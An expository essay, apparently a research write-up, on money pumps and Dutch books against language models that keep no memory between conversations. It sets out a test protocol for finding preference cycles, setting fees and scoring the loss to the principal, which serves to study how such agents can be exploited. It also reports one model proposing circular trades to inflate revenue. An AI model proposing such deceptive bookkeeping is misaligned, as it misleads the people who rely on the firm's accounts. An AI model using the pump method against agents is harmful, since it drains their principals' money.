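# Money pumps that run across separate conversations with a language model that has no memory

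## Money pumps, and what an agent without memory cannot see

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent at the time, that returns the agent to the good it started with but leaves it with less money. Philosophers and economists use the idea to argue about which preferences are rational. Usually, one person makes all the trades. A language model can be offered the same trades in separate conversations, none of which has a record of the others, and this makes it much less obvious who has lost what.

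### The pump

Our running example is an agent with cyclic preferences, meaning it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay $1 to swap a good for one it prefers. The agent starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, and finally A for B and $1. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers the good on offer, so it ends up with A again and $3 less. The trader can then repeat the same three trades.

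Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example of a money pump to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and the name to Edwards, Lindman and Phillips ten years later. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has three contracts on his desk: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate pays the dean $20 for each change of contract and ends up with the original offer, having lost $60.

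A sensible-looking rule can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a buyer choosing between two laptops prefers the one that is better on at least two of price, battery and screen. Laptop A is the cheapest, with the second-best battery and the worst screen. Laptop B is second on price, with the worst battery and the best screen. Laptop C is the most expensive, with the best battery and the second-best screen. A then beats B on price and battery, B beats C on price and screen, and C beats A on battery and screen. Gustafsson cites a 1954 example of May's that uses this rule, and points out that majority voting can produce cycles in the same way.

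A money-pump argument is meant to support an alleged requirement of rationality, here the requirement not to have cyclic preferences. On Gustafsson's definition, it must show that an agent who violates the requirement, but is otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decision problem it faced. One possible situation is enough, so such situations don't have to be common. Each swap may be perfectly reasonable given what the agent prefers. The argument is an objection to the structure of the preferences that make all the swaps reasonable together, not to any single choice.

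In Gustafsson's standard version, unlike the running example, the agent pays only at the last step, where it trades B for A with slightly less money. This step assumes that anyone who strictly prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so the trader can charge any amount within that margin. Without this assumption, the agent could escape the pump by never paying for anything. The running example needs a margin of more than $1 in all three comparisons.

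Gustafsson also requires that the trader not rely on knowledge the agent lacks, because losing money to somebody who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. Much of the dispute over language models depends on this condition. The agent in the standard version chooses myopically, assessing each trade as if it were the only choice it would ever make. A person who knew the whole sequence would foresee the last offer and could do better by accepting C in exchange for A and stopping there. Gustafsson finds the standard version unconvincing for this reason, and builds pumps that also work on agents with foresight.

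### Dutch books

An agent's probabilities can be exploited in the same way. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of an agent that assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a statement and its negation. The agent will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.02 to get $1 back.

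The encyclopedia's separate, fuller entry, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the general theorem. If the prices at which an agent will bet break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a net loss. Lehman and Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly that no such set exists if the prices obey the axioms. The agent considers each bet in the set fair, with an expected value of zero, and the loss appears only when somebody adds the bets up. The loss is sure only if the bets go ahead, and an incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookie or may decline to bet.

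*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) describes a Dutch book spread over time, in which a predictive model is offered a sequence of contracts that are each fair by its valuation at the time but together guarantee it a loss. This is possible when the model's current valuation of a payoff differs from its current expectation of how it will value that payoff after learning more. Let D be the total variation distance between the two conflicting predictive distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Under the paper's betting rules, the bookie's guaranteed profit is at most D/(1+D) of the model's initial wealth, or a fifth when D is 0.25.

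Rabinowicz treats money pumps and Dutch books as one family of arguments. In both, a bookie who knows no more than the agent gets her to act to her own guaranteed disadvantage because she violates a constraint on beliefs or preferences.

### What a language model reads

A language model's answer depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is the text the model can read when it produces an answer, including its instructions, the messages so far, and any attached documents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likens the context to a "working memory", as opposed to the text the model trained on.

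By default, a language model keeps no memory from one turn of a conversation to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers whose programs call the model, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history of the conversation with every request. OpenAI likewise tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". The twentieth turn of a conversation is thus a new call to the model that includes the nineteen earlier turns. The model's only evidence of what it did before is the text the developer chooses to send, which may include replies the model never wrote, since Anthropic allows developers to write them themselves.

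Both companies also offer to store the history so that a developer need not resend it each time. OpenAI has an interface for lasting conversations, and Anthropic is testing one that keeps a thread for a short while. The earlier text still enters the context, and OpenAI still bills for it as input when a developer chains one response to the next. The memory features of consumer products work in much the same way. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that Claude writes a note in one conversation and the software puts it into the context of a later one.

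An instance is one run of a model in one conversation. A fresh context is a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier ones. An agent is stateless if its answer depends only on the current context. A model with fixed weights and no stored notes, run in a fresh context for each trade, is stateless.

### What "agent" means here

The word asks for less than it may seem to. An agent, for these purposes, is whatever accepts some offers and refuses others, usually with somebody else's money. Economists read preferences off such choices without asking what goes on inside. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, do this with language models. They show the model a menu, make it answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word), and treat that token as its revealed preference. The probability that the model picks token i is

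P(i | x, τ) = exp(u_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j(x)/τ)

where x is the context, u_i(x) is the score the model computes for token i in that context, the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes choices more or less random. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is exactly the standard economic model of a chooser whose utilities carry some random noise.

History enters the formula only through x. This matters for a money pump because the model is equally likely to accept the same offer in the same words and setting, whatever it bought or sold an hour ago. The model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each answer to each context. The weights and the instructions fix this policy, and every instance uses it.

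If a model's choices cycle, a counterparty can use the cycle to extract wealth, and Buchanan and Foster point out that this wealth belongs to the principal, the person or firm the model chooses for. When Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose among portfolios that differed in risk and return, the choices were almost always transitive, meaning they did not cycle. But Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites work by Tak and colleagues that tested standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and found widespread violations. Andrews also cites work by Chadwick and colleagues that turned models' intransitive rankings into money pumps. The cycle of preferences over A, B and C is therefore an assumption of the example, and it may hold for a given model with some goods but not others.

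In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation in which language models run competing coffee businesses, one model turned down a circular deal. GPT-6 Astra, which ran a roaster with a revenue target, proposed on the first day that it and a rival each buy 30 kg of roasted coffee from the other at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times the most a consumer would pay. Both firms would then book a large sale. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ran the rival under the same target, declined, saying the revenue would have no economic substance. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, such trades went through. The plan was meant to inflate both firms' accounts, not to drain either firm, so it was not a money pump. But the proposal described both purchases in one message, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's refusal depended on seeing them together.

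### The same trades in three conversations

Now suppose the trader opens a new conversation for each swap. An ordinary database tracks what the principal owns, and each conversation begins with a statement of the current holding only.

| Conversation | What the model reads | Answer | Trader's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You hold A. You may swap it for C for $1. | Accept | $1 |
| 2 | You hold C. You may swap it for B for $1. | Accept | $2 |
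| 3 | You hold B. You may swap it for A for $1. | Accept | $3 |

Each offer is a fair upgrade at a price the agent is willing to pay. The last column appears only in the trader's ledger, which no instance of the model sees. In the third conversation, the model sees exactly the text it would see if its principal had always owned B and had never met this trader. A stateless agent must therefore be equally likely to accept in both cases. If it refused the third trade to avoid the pump, it would also refuse when the principal had always owned B, and so turn down a trade that is good by its own preferences.

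A model that saw the first two swaps might refuse the third, because seeing that the swaps form a circle could lead it to distrust its own ranking or expect a fourth offer. It might also accept, since an agent that sticks to its preferences still prefers A less a dollar to B, and the first $2 are gone either way. But any such refusal depends on a record of the two earlier swaps, which the third conversation doesn't contain, so the model has no grounds to refuse. Myopic choice is one of several ways Gustafsson's agent can choose, but it is nearly the only way available to a model without memory.

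Deployed models commonly run in separate sessions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) puts each of its forecasting questions to an independent session to mimic services where questions come from users who share no context. A firm that lets a model approve purchases one request at a time has much the same setup, and may have created it without considering money pumps.

Exploitability here is the sure loss that a trader who knows no more than the agent can extract from it, under stated rules about offers. Whose exploitability this is depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the instance in the third conversation, the trader knows about two swaps that the agent does not, so Gustafsson's condition seems not to be met. That instance paid $1 and got something it preferred to what it had. If the agent is the policy, a single rule accepted all three offers, and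 the ring was in the rule before the first conversation began. The principal loses $3 on either account. Andrews notes that tests of coherence check answers "attributed to a single agent", and recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions. That is sound advice for designing a test, but it assumes the attribution is settled, and people disagree about the attribution when the conversations are separate.

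A note at the top of the third conversation listing the two earlier swaps would give the model the evidence it lacked. But a model with cyclic preferences could read the note and still pay the last dollar, and only an experiment can show how often a given model would.

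## How a trade chain across separate conversations is built and scored

The experiment needs a cycle in the model's own choices, a fee the model will pay at each step, and a way to offer the same swaps both when the model can see the others and when it can't. There seems to be no standard procedure, but researchers already have methods for most of these parts, and a tester can combine them.

### Finding a cycle

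The tester first shows the model two goods in a fresh context and asks which it would rather have, repeating this for each pair until there is a reliable estimate of how often the model picks each good. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) did this with seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items, or 1,225 pairs per set: jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, US cities and radioactive isotopes. The models saw every pair in four wordings and both orders, with randomly assigned labels, because earlier work had found that wording, order and labels can all sway the answer.

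The answers contained cycles. When asked which of two people the car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found mostly transitive choices, with violations only in the versions tuned for chat. Those models are old now, and a tester has to check each new model for cycles.

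Some cycles will appear by chance. Fifty goods make 19,600 sets of three, and if a fair coin decided every pair, about a quarter of those sets would show a majority cycle. A tester who picks the most promising set out of thousands is partly selecting for luck, and so needs to measure the percentages again on new answers before any trading starts.

There is also a test for whether noise could explain the whole pattern. If a model has one ranking and merely applies it unreliably, its choice probabilities should satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

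P(i over k) ≥ max[P(i over j), P(j over k)]

whenever both probabilities on the right are at least 1/2. In words, if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i should beat k at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two contests. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from this condition and compared it with the shortfall that a single noisy ranking would produce. The real one was significantly larger for nearly every pairing of model and item set. When they looked only at answers given under one wording and one order, the models were still significantly intransitive.

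A shortfall doesn't guarantee a pump, however. If i beats j 90% of the time, j beats k 90% of the time and i beats k only 60% of the time, the condition fails, but most choices still favor i over both j and k, so there is no cycle. The tester needs majorities for i over j, j over k and k over i, and each must hold even when the model is charged a fee to trade.

### Finding a fee

To learn what a model will pay for a swap, it's safer to post a fee and see whether the model accepts than to ask it for a price, because *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* found that a model's prices and choices can disagree when they come from separate sessions. The tester offers each swap free, then at 10 cents, 50 cents, $1 and so on, many times at each level and always in a new conversation. Acceptance should fall as the fee rises. If it doesn't, the model is probably not weighing the fee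 at all, and its later "losses" mean little. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, used a similar check on medical diagnosis. They sorted cases by the probability of disease the model had stated, and flagged every place where the model's choices between two actions moved in the wrong direction.

Some agents with cyclic preferences may refuse every fee. If a dollar is too much, the trader can try a cent, but *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, an online post, argues that a small enough payment need not exist. A lottery in which the agent pays $1 with some tiny probability doesn't solve this, because someone has to generate an event with that probability, and physics limits how rare such an event can be. An agent whose preferences were too weak to justify even the smallest possible payment would trade around the cycle for free indefinitely but never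 pay. In the discussion, one reader suggests that a dollar owed only if a cheap lottery ticket wins is small enough for practical purposes. The reply is that what counts as small enough depends only on the agent's own preferences.

The post also says that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C, and that the point probably has no implications. With a language model, a tester can set a fee of a millionth of a cent, but no principal would notice losing it. It therefore makes sense to run the cycle without a fee as well and report that result separately. A model that completes the free cycle but refuses to pay one cent has cyclic choices but is not meaningfully exploitable, although its principal still pays for running the conversations.

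One kind of cycle needs no fee. *Incoherent Values?*, a preprint on the coherence of models' values, looks for cases in which a model prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, where A+ is a better version of A. Suppose the agent starts with A+. It swaps A+ for B, then B for A, and ends up with a worse version of what it had. The trader charges nothing for either swap but keeps the difference between A+ and A. If that difference is a $20 gift card, the agent loses $20.

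### Running the same swaps three ways

With a cycle and a fee in hand, the tester offers the same three swaps, in the same words, under three conditions.

In the fresh-context condition, each swap takes place in a new conversation, and a program outside the model writes the current holding into each offer. Yamin and colleagues also used separate context windows, asking language models for the probability in one and the action in another. This avoided an effect found in experiments on people, where asking for a belief can influence the action that follows.

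The program must carry the current holding into each new conversation without the trade history. Showing a cash balance can easily break this rule. If the balance is $100 in the first conversation and $98 in the third, the third offer no longer matches what an owner who had always held B would see, and an odd balance might hint at earlier purchases. It's cleaner to leave the balance out and say that the buyer can afford the fee. Any memory feature must also be off.

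The visible cycle puts all three offers in one conversation, with the model's replies in between, so the model can see that the third swap brings it back to where it started. The third offer is made only in runs where the model accepted the first two, and these may be the runs where it is least likely to notice anything. Some developer interfaces accept replies the model never wrote, so the tester can also script the first two acceptances and make the third offer in every run. A scripted acceptance may not match what the model would have done, so it's worth running both versions.

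The memory condition again uses separate conversations, but each new one includes a record of the earlier swaps. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used a similar setup in a simulated stock market with fourteen language models. At the start of each round, the program sent every agent the past prices, its own completed trades, its current balances, and two text files of plans and observations it had written in earlier rounds. Sending only the balances would create a fresh-context condition. The trade record and the two files are different forms of memory, which a tester could add one at a time. To check that a change comes from the content of the record and not from the longer prompt, the tester can use an irrelevant note of the same length in some runs.

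### What each prompt has to state

Each offer must state what the principal holds, what the swap costs, and what the principal is trying to achieve. Testers are most likely to leave out the goal, and without it the answers are very hard to interpret.

If a model is offered "item C" in exchange for "item A" and $1, without being told what either item is for, its answer may not show which one it prefers. It may refuse because it sees no reason to spend money on an unexplained object, or accept because it assumes the prompt's writer wants the trade to happen. With people, an experimenter can usually assume that more money is better and pay them for good choices. Yamin and colleagues point out that assuming a particular utility for a language model is hard to justify, and that it's difficult to give one a credible incentive in a simulation. Ouyang and Sui dealt with this by telling their traders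 to maximise their own earnings.

Stating a goal in the prompt also answers an old objection to money pumps, that the victim may want what he is paying for. If the prompt describes a firm that needs one laptop for one engineer and has other uses for its money, the $3 it spends going from A back to A is a loss by the standard the model was working to. Commenters in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online discussion, raise the objection with the example of a gambler who keeps losing, who they say is just paying for a service he wants. They add that any pump can be redefined as a non-pump by saying the victim enjoys it, and one of them concludes that behaviour alone can't always separate a preference from a bias.

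The goal can also be too specific. If the tester states that laptop A is worth $900 to the firm, B $880 and C $860, the model only has to do arithmetic, and its own preferences cannot produce a cycle. A workable prompt states what the goods are for and how much money is worth, but leaves the model to compare the goods. It should also stay the same across all three swaps. Andrews cites a study by Wen which found that giving models specialist roles, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made their choices substantially less consistent with a single utility function. If the tester changes the role between swaps, that change may produce a cycle that would not appear under a fixed prompt.

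### Counting the loss

The agents in this part are imaginary and only illustrate the scoring. Suppose a loop has three swaps, each swap costs the model $1, the model accepts each with probability 0.9, and a refusal ends the chain. The loop closes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Each later swap happens only if the model accepted the earlier ones, so the trader makes an average of 90 cents from the first swap, 81 cents from the second and 73 cents from the third, for an expected total of $2.44.

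Only closed loops show a sure loss, and in the first example they account for $2.19 of the $2.44 take. The rest can come from ordinary trades. For example, an agent that ranks A over B over C and starts with C might pay $1 for B, pay $1 for A, and stop. The trader has $2, but the principal has a better laptop and no reason to complain. A tester should report the closing rate alongside the take, because the take alone can make ordinary upgrades look like exploitation.

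Now change the rule so that the trader can repeat a refused offer in a new conversation. If the acceptance probability for a swap is q, the trader needs 1/q conversations on average to complete it. A full lap takes the sum of these numbers over the three swaps and earns $3, so

take per conversation = 3 / (1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + 1/q₃)

If q = 0.9 for every swap, the take is 90 cents per conversation. A model that flips a fair coin for every offer yields 50 cents. The agent that ranks A over B over C and errs 2% of the time accepts two of the swaps with probability 0.98 and the bad one, A for C, with probability 0.02. One lap then takes about 52 conversations and yields about 6 cents per conversation.

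A trader with unlimited retries can pump any agent that has some chance of accepting each swap. A person would notice the same offer being made fifty times, but a stateless agent treats it as new each time. The principal does lose money, but the loss is weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Capping retries helps. If the trader can make each offer at most three times, the loop closes 99.7% of the time for the agent with q = 0.9 and about 6% of the time for the transitive agent with 2% errors. It still closes 67% of the time for the coin-flipper, so the tester also needs a noise baseline.

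| Imaginary agent | Chance of accepting each swap | Loop closes (one try each) | Take per conversation (unlimited retries) | Same, with the cycle reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, with some noise | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 72.9% | $0.90 | $0.10 |
| Accepts everything | 1, 1, 1 | 100% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Draws one of three rankings at random | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 29.6% | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 12.5% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
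| Transitive, errs 2% of the time | 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 1.9% | $0.06 | $0.03 |

The third row matters because of how Chawla and colleagues explain the cycles they found. They propose that a model has several rankings, each transitive, and that any of them may produce a given answer, so cycles arise as they do in majority voting. But any one ranking of A, B and C can favour at most two of the three swaps, since favouring all three would make it a cycle. The three acceptance probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 2, however the agent mixes its rankings. The take per conversation, in dollars, is the harmonic mean of these probabilities, so it can't exceed two-thirds of a dollar. If acceptances reflect preferences at all, neither noise nor a mixture of transitive rankings can account for a take well above 67 cents. A lower take is harder to interpret, and the tester has to compare it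 with the results of simulated agents run through the same protocol.

In the fresh-context condition, the closing rate is the product of the three acceptance rates, because nothing passes from one conversation to the next. A tester who has measured those rates with single offers can therefore calculate the closing rate in advance, and running the chain mostly checks that nothing has leaked between conversations. The product rule need not hold when the model can see or remember earlier swaps. If a model closed 73% of loops across fresh contexts and 40% in a visible cycle, the 33-point gap would measure the effect of seeing the other trades. With 100 chains in each condition, each percentage has a standard error of four or five points, so a gap that size would be easy to detect.

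Economists also measure cycles without running any trades. They record which bundle of goods a shopper buys at different prices and calculate how much a trader could have made from the inconsistencies. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example with three purchases. At the first set of prices, the shopper spends 11 on a bundle when the second bundle would have cost 8. At the second set of prices, the shopper buys the second bundle for 9 when the first would have cost 7. The first purchase suggests that the shopper prefers the first bundle, the second suggests the reverse, and the two gaps add up to 5. A cycle through all three purchases yields 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. In the opposite direction, one of the steps is −4, and the index counts any cycle with a negative step as zero. Andrews describes such indices as measuring what an adversary could extract in principle. The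 trading protocol measures what the model actually gives up, which may be much less if it refuses to pay the fee.

The size of a Dutch book is harder to measure. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether models can do Bayesian inference in context, records only whether one exists, because anyone can enlarge the sure loss by multiplying all the stakes. Andrews instead limits the total stake to $1 and calculates the largest guaranteed profit, which is one cent for the earlier agent that assigns probability 0.51 to both a statement and its negation. For a money pump, the fee a model will accept is a more natural measure of size, at least for a single lap.

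### Controls

The most useful control is to run the cycle backwards. The agent in the running example pays to go from A to C to B and back to A, so it should refuse to pay for the reverse trip. If it pays in both directions, it is just agreeing to offers, which is no evidence that its preferences cycle. In the table, the agent that accepts everything earns the trader more than the cyclic agent does, and only the reversed run distinguishes them. (For every agent except the one that accepts everything, the last column assumes that the chance of accepting a reversed swap is one minus the chance of accepting the original.) The agent that accepts everything and the coin-flipper each yield the same amount in both directions, so subtracting the reversed take from the forward take leaves nothing for either of them and 80 cents for the cyclic agent.

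The tester should also vary the order of "accept" and "decline" and the wording of the offers between chains, but keep both fixed within a chain. Otherwise, a model that tends to choose whichever option comes first could be led through a cycle of trades just by reordering the options.

A dominated trade is one that no sensible agent would accept, such as paying $1 to swap a laptop for the same laptop without its charger. If a model accepts such a trade 30% of the time, a good share of its other acceptances probably have nothing to do with preference either. The gamble experiment that compared choices with prices included eight dominance checks. Buchanan and Foster instead added a clearly worse portfolio to a menu of two and checked whether the odds between the original two stayed the same. Their test would be useful here if an offer ever gives the model more than one swap to choose from.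 An equally easy check in the opposite direction is to offer an obviously good swap for free and see whether the model refuses trades in general.

### What researchers have run so far

*Dutch Books and Money Pumps: Rectifying Vulnerabilities in LLMs through Rationality* (2025), by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, is the best-known attempt to money-pump language models. Andrews cites it, as do Andrews and Sarkar. Andrews gives a one-sentence summary of the money pumps and of the Dutch books built from models' incoherent probabilities, without specifying the goods, the fees or the number of conversations. It is therefore unclear from the summary whether the models accepted a chain of real offers or whether the researchers derived the pumps from the models' rankings without offering any trades.

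The subtitle refers to a repair, but Andrews describes no result from one. He does write that violations of rationality are "amenable to intervention", and the improvement he cites alongside the pumps comes from Tak and colleagues, who found that models satisfied the axioms of rational choice substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens. That finding is evidence about the rankings a pump would need, but it doesn't show that anyone has stopped a pump in progress.

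No published study appears to have run the same trade cycle under three conditions: with the whole cycle visible, across fresh contexts, and with memory. *From Prompts to Posteriors* looked for Dutch books across separate chats, but it used bets, which don't change what the model holds at the start of the next conversation. Ouyang and Sui gave their traders memory from round to round but didn't offer them a cycle. Chawla and colleagues found cycles but charged no fees for the trades. Any estimate of how much memory or seeing the whole cycle protects a model from a money pump is therefore an inference from other tasks, until a study runs all three conditions with the same goods and fees.

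## The case for counting all the conversations as one exploitable agent

Two arguments treat the $3 loss across three fresh contexts as the exploitation of a single thing. According to the policy argument, the agent is the rule that determines the model's answers in every conversation, and a rule that accepts all three swaps has cyclic preferences no matter how far apart the answers are. According to the owner's-loss argument, the deployed system is exploitable because one account paid for all three swaps, regardless of what counts as the agent.

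### One rule behind every answer

A hypothetical man forgets everything overnight and keeps a card by his bed that lists what he owns. On Monday the card lists A, and he pays a trader $1 to swap it for C. On Tuesday he pays $1 to swap C for B, and on Wednesday he pays $1 to swap B for A. Most people would say that one man has lost $3, even though he never knew his trades formed a cycle.

The man can be exploited because his preferences are circular, and forgetting only stops him from noticing the circle. Suppose he forgot just as much but preferred A to B, B to C, and A to C. He would turn down C on Monday, and the trader could come back every morning for a year without earning a cent. Every swap he accepted would move him up his own ranking, so no series of swaps could bring him back to where he started.

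The policy argument treats a language model in the same way. If the model's policy would accept all three swaps, the policy itself is circular, regardless of what the model can remember.

Some arithmetic strengthens the argument. Suppose the owner puts a fixed dollar value on each good: v_A, v_B and v_C. The owner's gain from a swap is the value of what comes in, minus the value of what goes out, minus the $1 fee. Over the whole loop, the gains are

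(v_C − v_A − 1) + (v_B − v_C − 1) + (v_A − v_B − 1) = −3

The changes in value cancel over the three swaps, so at least one swap must lose the owner a dollar or more. If the owner values C at $1 more than A, and B at $2 more than A, the first two swaps break even and the third loses the whole $3. A policy that accepts all three therefore gives at least one answer that would be bad even if the other two conversations had never happened. The loop alone isn't enough to identify that answer. The proof assumes that the owner has stable values, which don't exist if the owner's own preferences go in a circle.

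The trader can run the pump without keeping track of the earlier swaps. He can write a price list with three standing offers and leave it to a machine that looks up the current holding and makes the matching offer. The machine keeps no records. In the third conversation it has only two facts, that the principal holds B and that A is available for $1, and the model reads both. The machine still collects $3 a lap, so the profit doesn't depend on the trader knowing about swaps that the model doesn't, an advantage Gustafsson rules out.

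Whoever wrote the price list had to know the model's preferences. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, raises the same issue about Dutch books: the bookie must know the agent's probabilities, so the agent must know them too if the contest is to be fair. A language model comes fairly close to meeting this condition. Each instance runs on the weights that produce all three answers, so it could in principle find the cycle by putting the three comparisons to itself. But it would rarely have a reason to, and it is debatable whether an ability it never uses counts as knowledge.

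Game theorists already have a way to treat a forgetful decision-maker as one player. They group together the decision points that the player can't tell apart, and a strategy assigns one set of probabilities to each group. A language model's policy has the same form, since it assigns one set of probabilities to each context. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example that we can picture as a driver passing up to three identical exits, with no memory of how many she has passed. Leaving at the third exit pays 10, driving past all three pays 1, and leaving earlier pays nothing. If she drives on with probability c at each exit, her expected payoff is

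U(c) = c³ + 10c²(1 − c)

Always driving on gives her 1 and always leaving gives her 0. The best rule is to drive on with probability 20/27, or about 74%, which gives her about 1.83. A theorist can calculate this score for the rule as a whole without deciding whether the driver at the second exit is the same agent as the driver at the first.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, extend this approach to software. They write that when users deploy the same source code in many contexts, it can still be useful to consider all the copies as a single agent, although the copies don't share information. This modest claim seems right, because the mathematics shows only that someone can consistently score all the copies as one player, not that they are one.

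### Deciding one offer at a time

Rabinowicz argues that a trader can exploit an agent, even one with cyclic preferences, only if she is "disunified", meaning that she decides on each issue separately instead of deciding on all of them together. This assumes that she is competent at logic and arithmetic and would rather be better off than worse off. If she considered the three swaps together, she would see that refusing them all leaves her with A and saves $3. She might still accept one or two, but she wouldn't accept all three.

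He concludes that money pumps and Dutch books support only conditional advice that an agent should keep her preferences free of cycles if she is going to make her decisions piecemeal. The value of this safeguard depends on how piecemeal her decisions are. People can make their decisions less piecemeal by making plans and sticking to them, though this has drawbacks. A stateless model can't do this across conversations, so it always meets the condition and the advice always applies. Because the model can't act on the advice, either the developer has to train a different policy or the firm has to change the instructions.

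Another of Rabinowicz's conclusions doesn't hold for language models. He finds exploitation over time more worrying than exploitation at a single moment, because an agent who is offered several bets at once can easily consider them together. She would need "artificial blinkers" to take them one by one, and he suspects that this kind of disunity is "a purely theoretical construct". But a firm can open three conversations with a language model in the same second and offer one bet in each, and no instance has access to the other two conversations. The classic Dutch book, which offers all its bets at once, is therefore as practical a concern as a money pump spread over a week.

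The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose objections Rabinowicz discusses, denies that a loss over time shows any irrationality. At the first offer, the agent can predict her later choices but can't make them yet. She never has the option, at any one time, of refusing every offer, so she never picks an option that is worse than another she has. Levi compares her losses to a tax on her preferences, which he holds is not irrational to pay.

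Levi's objection is very strong when applied to a single conversation. The instance that answers the third offer can't undo the first answer, and the instance that answers the first can't bind the third. Rabinowicz replies by imagining an agent who could settle the whole sequence in advance but never does. No instance fits that description, but the developer does, because before deployment the developer can choose between a policy that accepts all three swaps and one that refuses all three. An owner who starts with A ends up $3 richer under the policy that refuses. Levi's objection therefore defends the instances against the charge of irrationality, but not the policy. Gustafsson answers a similar objection by saying that the agent can't secure the better sequence because her preferences are cyclic. This is literally true of a model, since the first instance can't rely on the third to refuse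 when the same rule determines both answers.

Levi later added that an agent who could decide jointly and doesn't is irrational, whatever her preferences. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, because almost every real decision ignores some available option. If Levi were right, the blame in our case would shift to the firm that split the purchases across conversations. Sometimes the firm would deserve it, but it may also have good reasons for the split. For example, Tewolde and colleagues mention that designers may want an agent to forget sensitive data after using it.

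The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* criticizes what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, an assumption behind his more sophisticated pumps. Under this assumption, whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. The post interprets this to mean that agents have no memory, and calls the assumption very restrictive. That interpretation is slightly too strong, because someone can remember the past and still think it gives her no reason to choose differently now. The objection is still somewhat persuasive for people, who often think that how they got here matters, but it has almost no force for a model without memory.

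Levi also thinks that we can condemn cyclic preferences without a money pump. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, illustrates this reasoning with a man who chooses once from three options and faces no trader. Whatever he picks, he prefers one of the others. If this shows that his preferences are defective, a cyclic policy is defective even if no trade ever happens.

It fits language models rather badly, however. Buchanan and Foster point out that within one context the model gives every possible answer a score, and scores can't go in a circle. If the menu lists A, B and C together, the model picks one. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" when the agent can still choose rationally from the whole set, and he argues that a trader can pump a piecemeal decider with a benign cycle as easily as one whose cycle isn't benign. A model's cycle may well be benign, although picking an option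 doesn't show that the choice is rational. If so, the cycle causes losses when the goods are offered in pairs, and the case against the policy has to rest on those losses.

### Whether predicting the next word makes cycles inevitable

So far, the policy argument applies only if the policy accepts all three swaps. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a philosophy paper, makes the stronger claim that any system that works by predicting the next word must have incoherent probabilities and intransitive choices.

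An agent that assigns a value to each laptop and picks the one with the higher value can't choose in a circle, because if A is worth more than B and B more than C, then A is worth more than C. A next-word predictor instead estimates how a text is likely to continue. "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" are three different texts, and the likely answers to the first two don't determine the likely answer to the third, so the predictor's choices can form a circle.

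Accurate prediction can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose the training text comes from equal numbers of three kinds of reviewer. From best to worst, one kind ranks three laptops A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of reviewers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A perfect predictor gives each of these answers a probability of two-thirds. If the developer sets the temperature close to zero, the model almost always gives the more likely answer, so its choices form a cycle. Each reviewer's ranking is consistent, and more accurate prediction can't remove the cycle because the predictions are already perfect.

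Temperature also affects the 67-cent ceiling on what the trader can earn from a mixture of consistent rankings. That ceiling assumed that the model draws one ranking at random for each answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds that the model accepts a swap rise from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, if the fee doesn't affect its choice. It then accepts each swap with probability 0.8, and the trader's take rises to 80 cents. A tester who finds a take above 67 cents should therefore check the temperature before ruling out a mixture of rankings in the training text.

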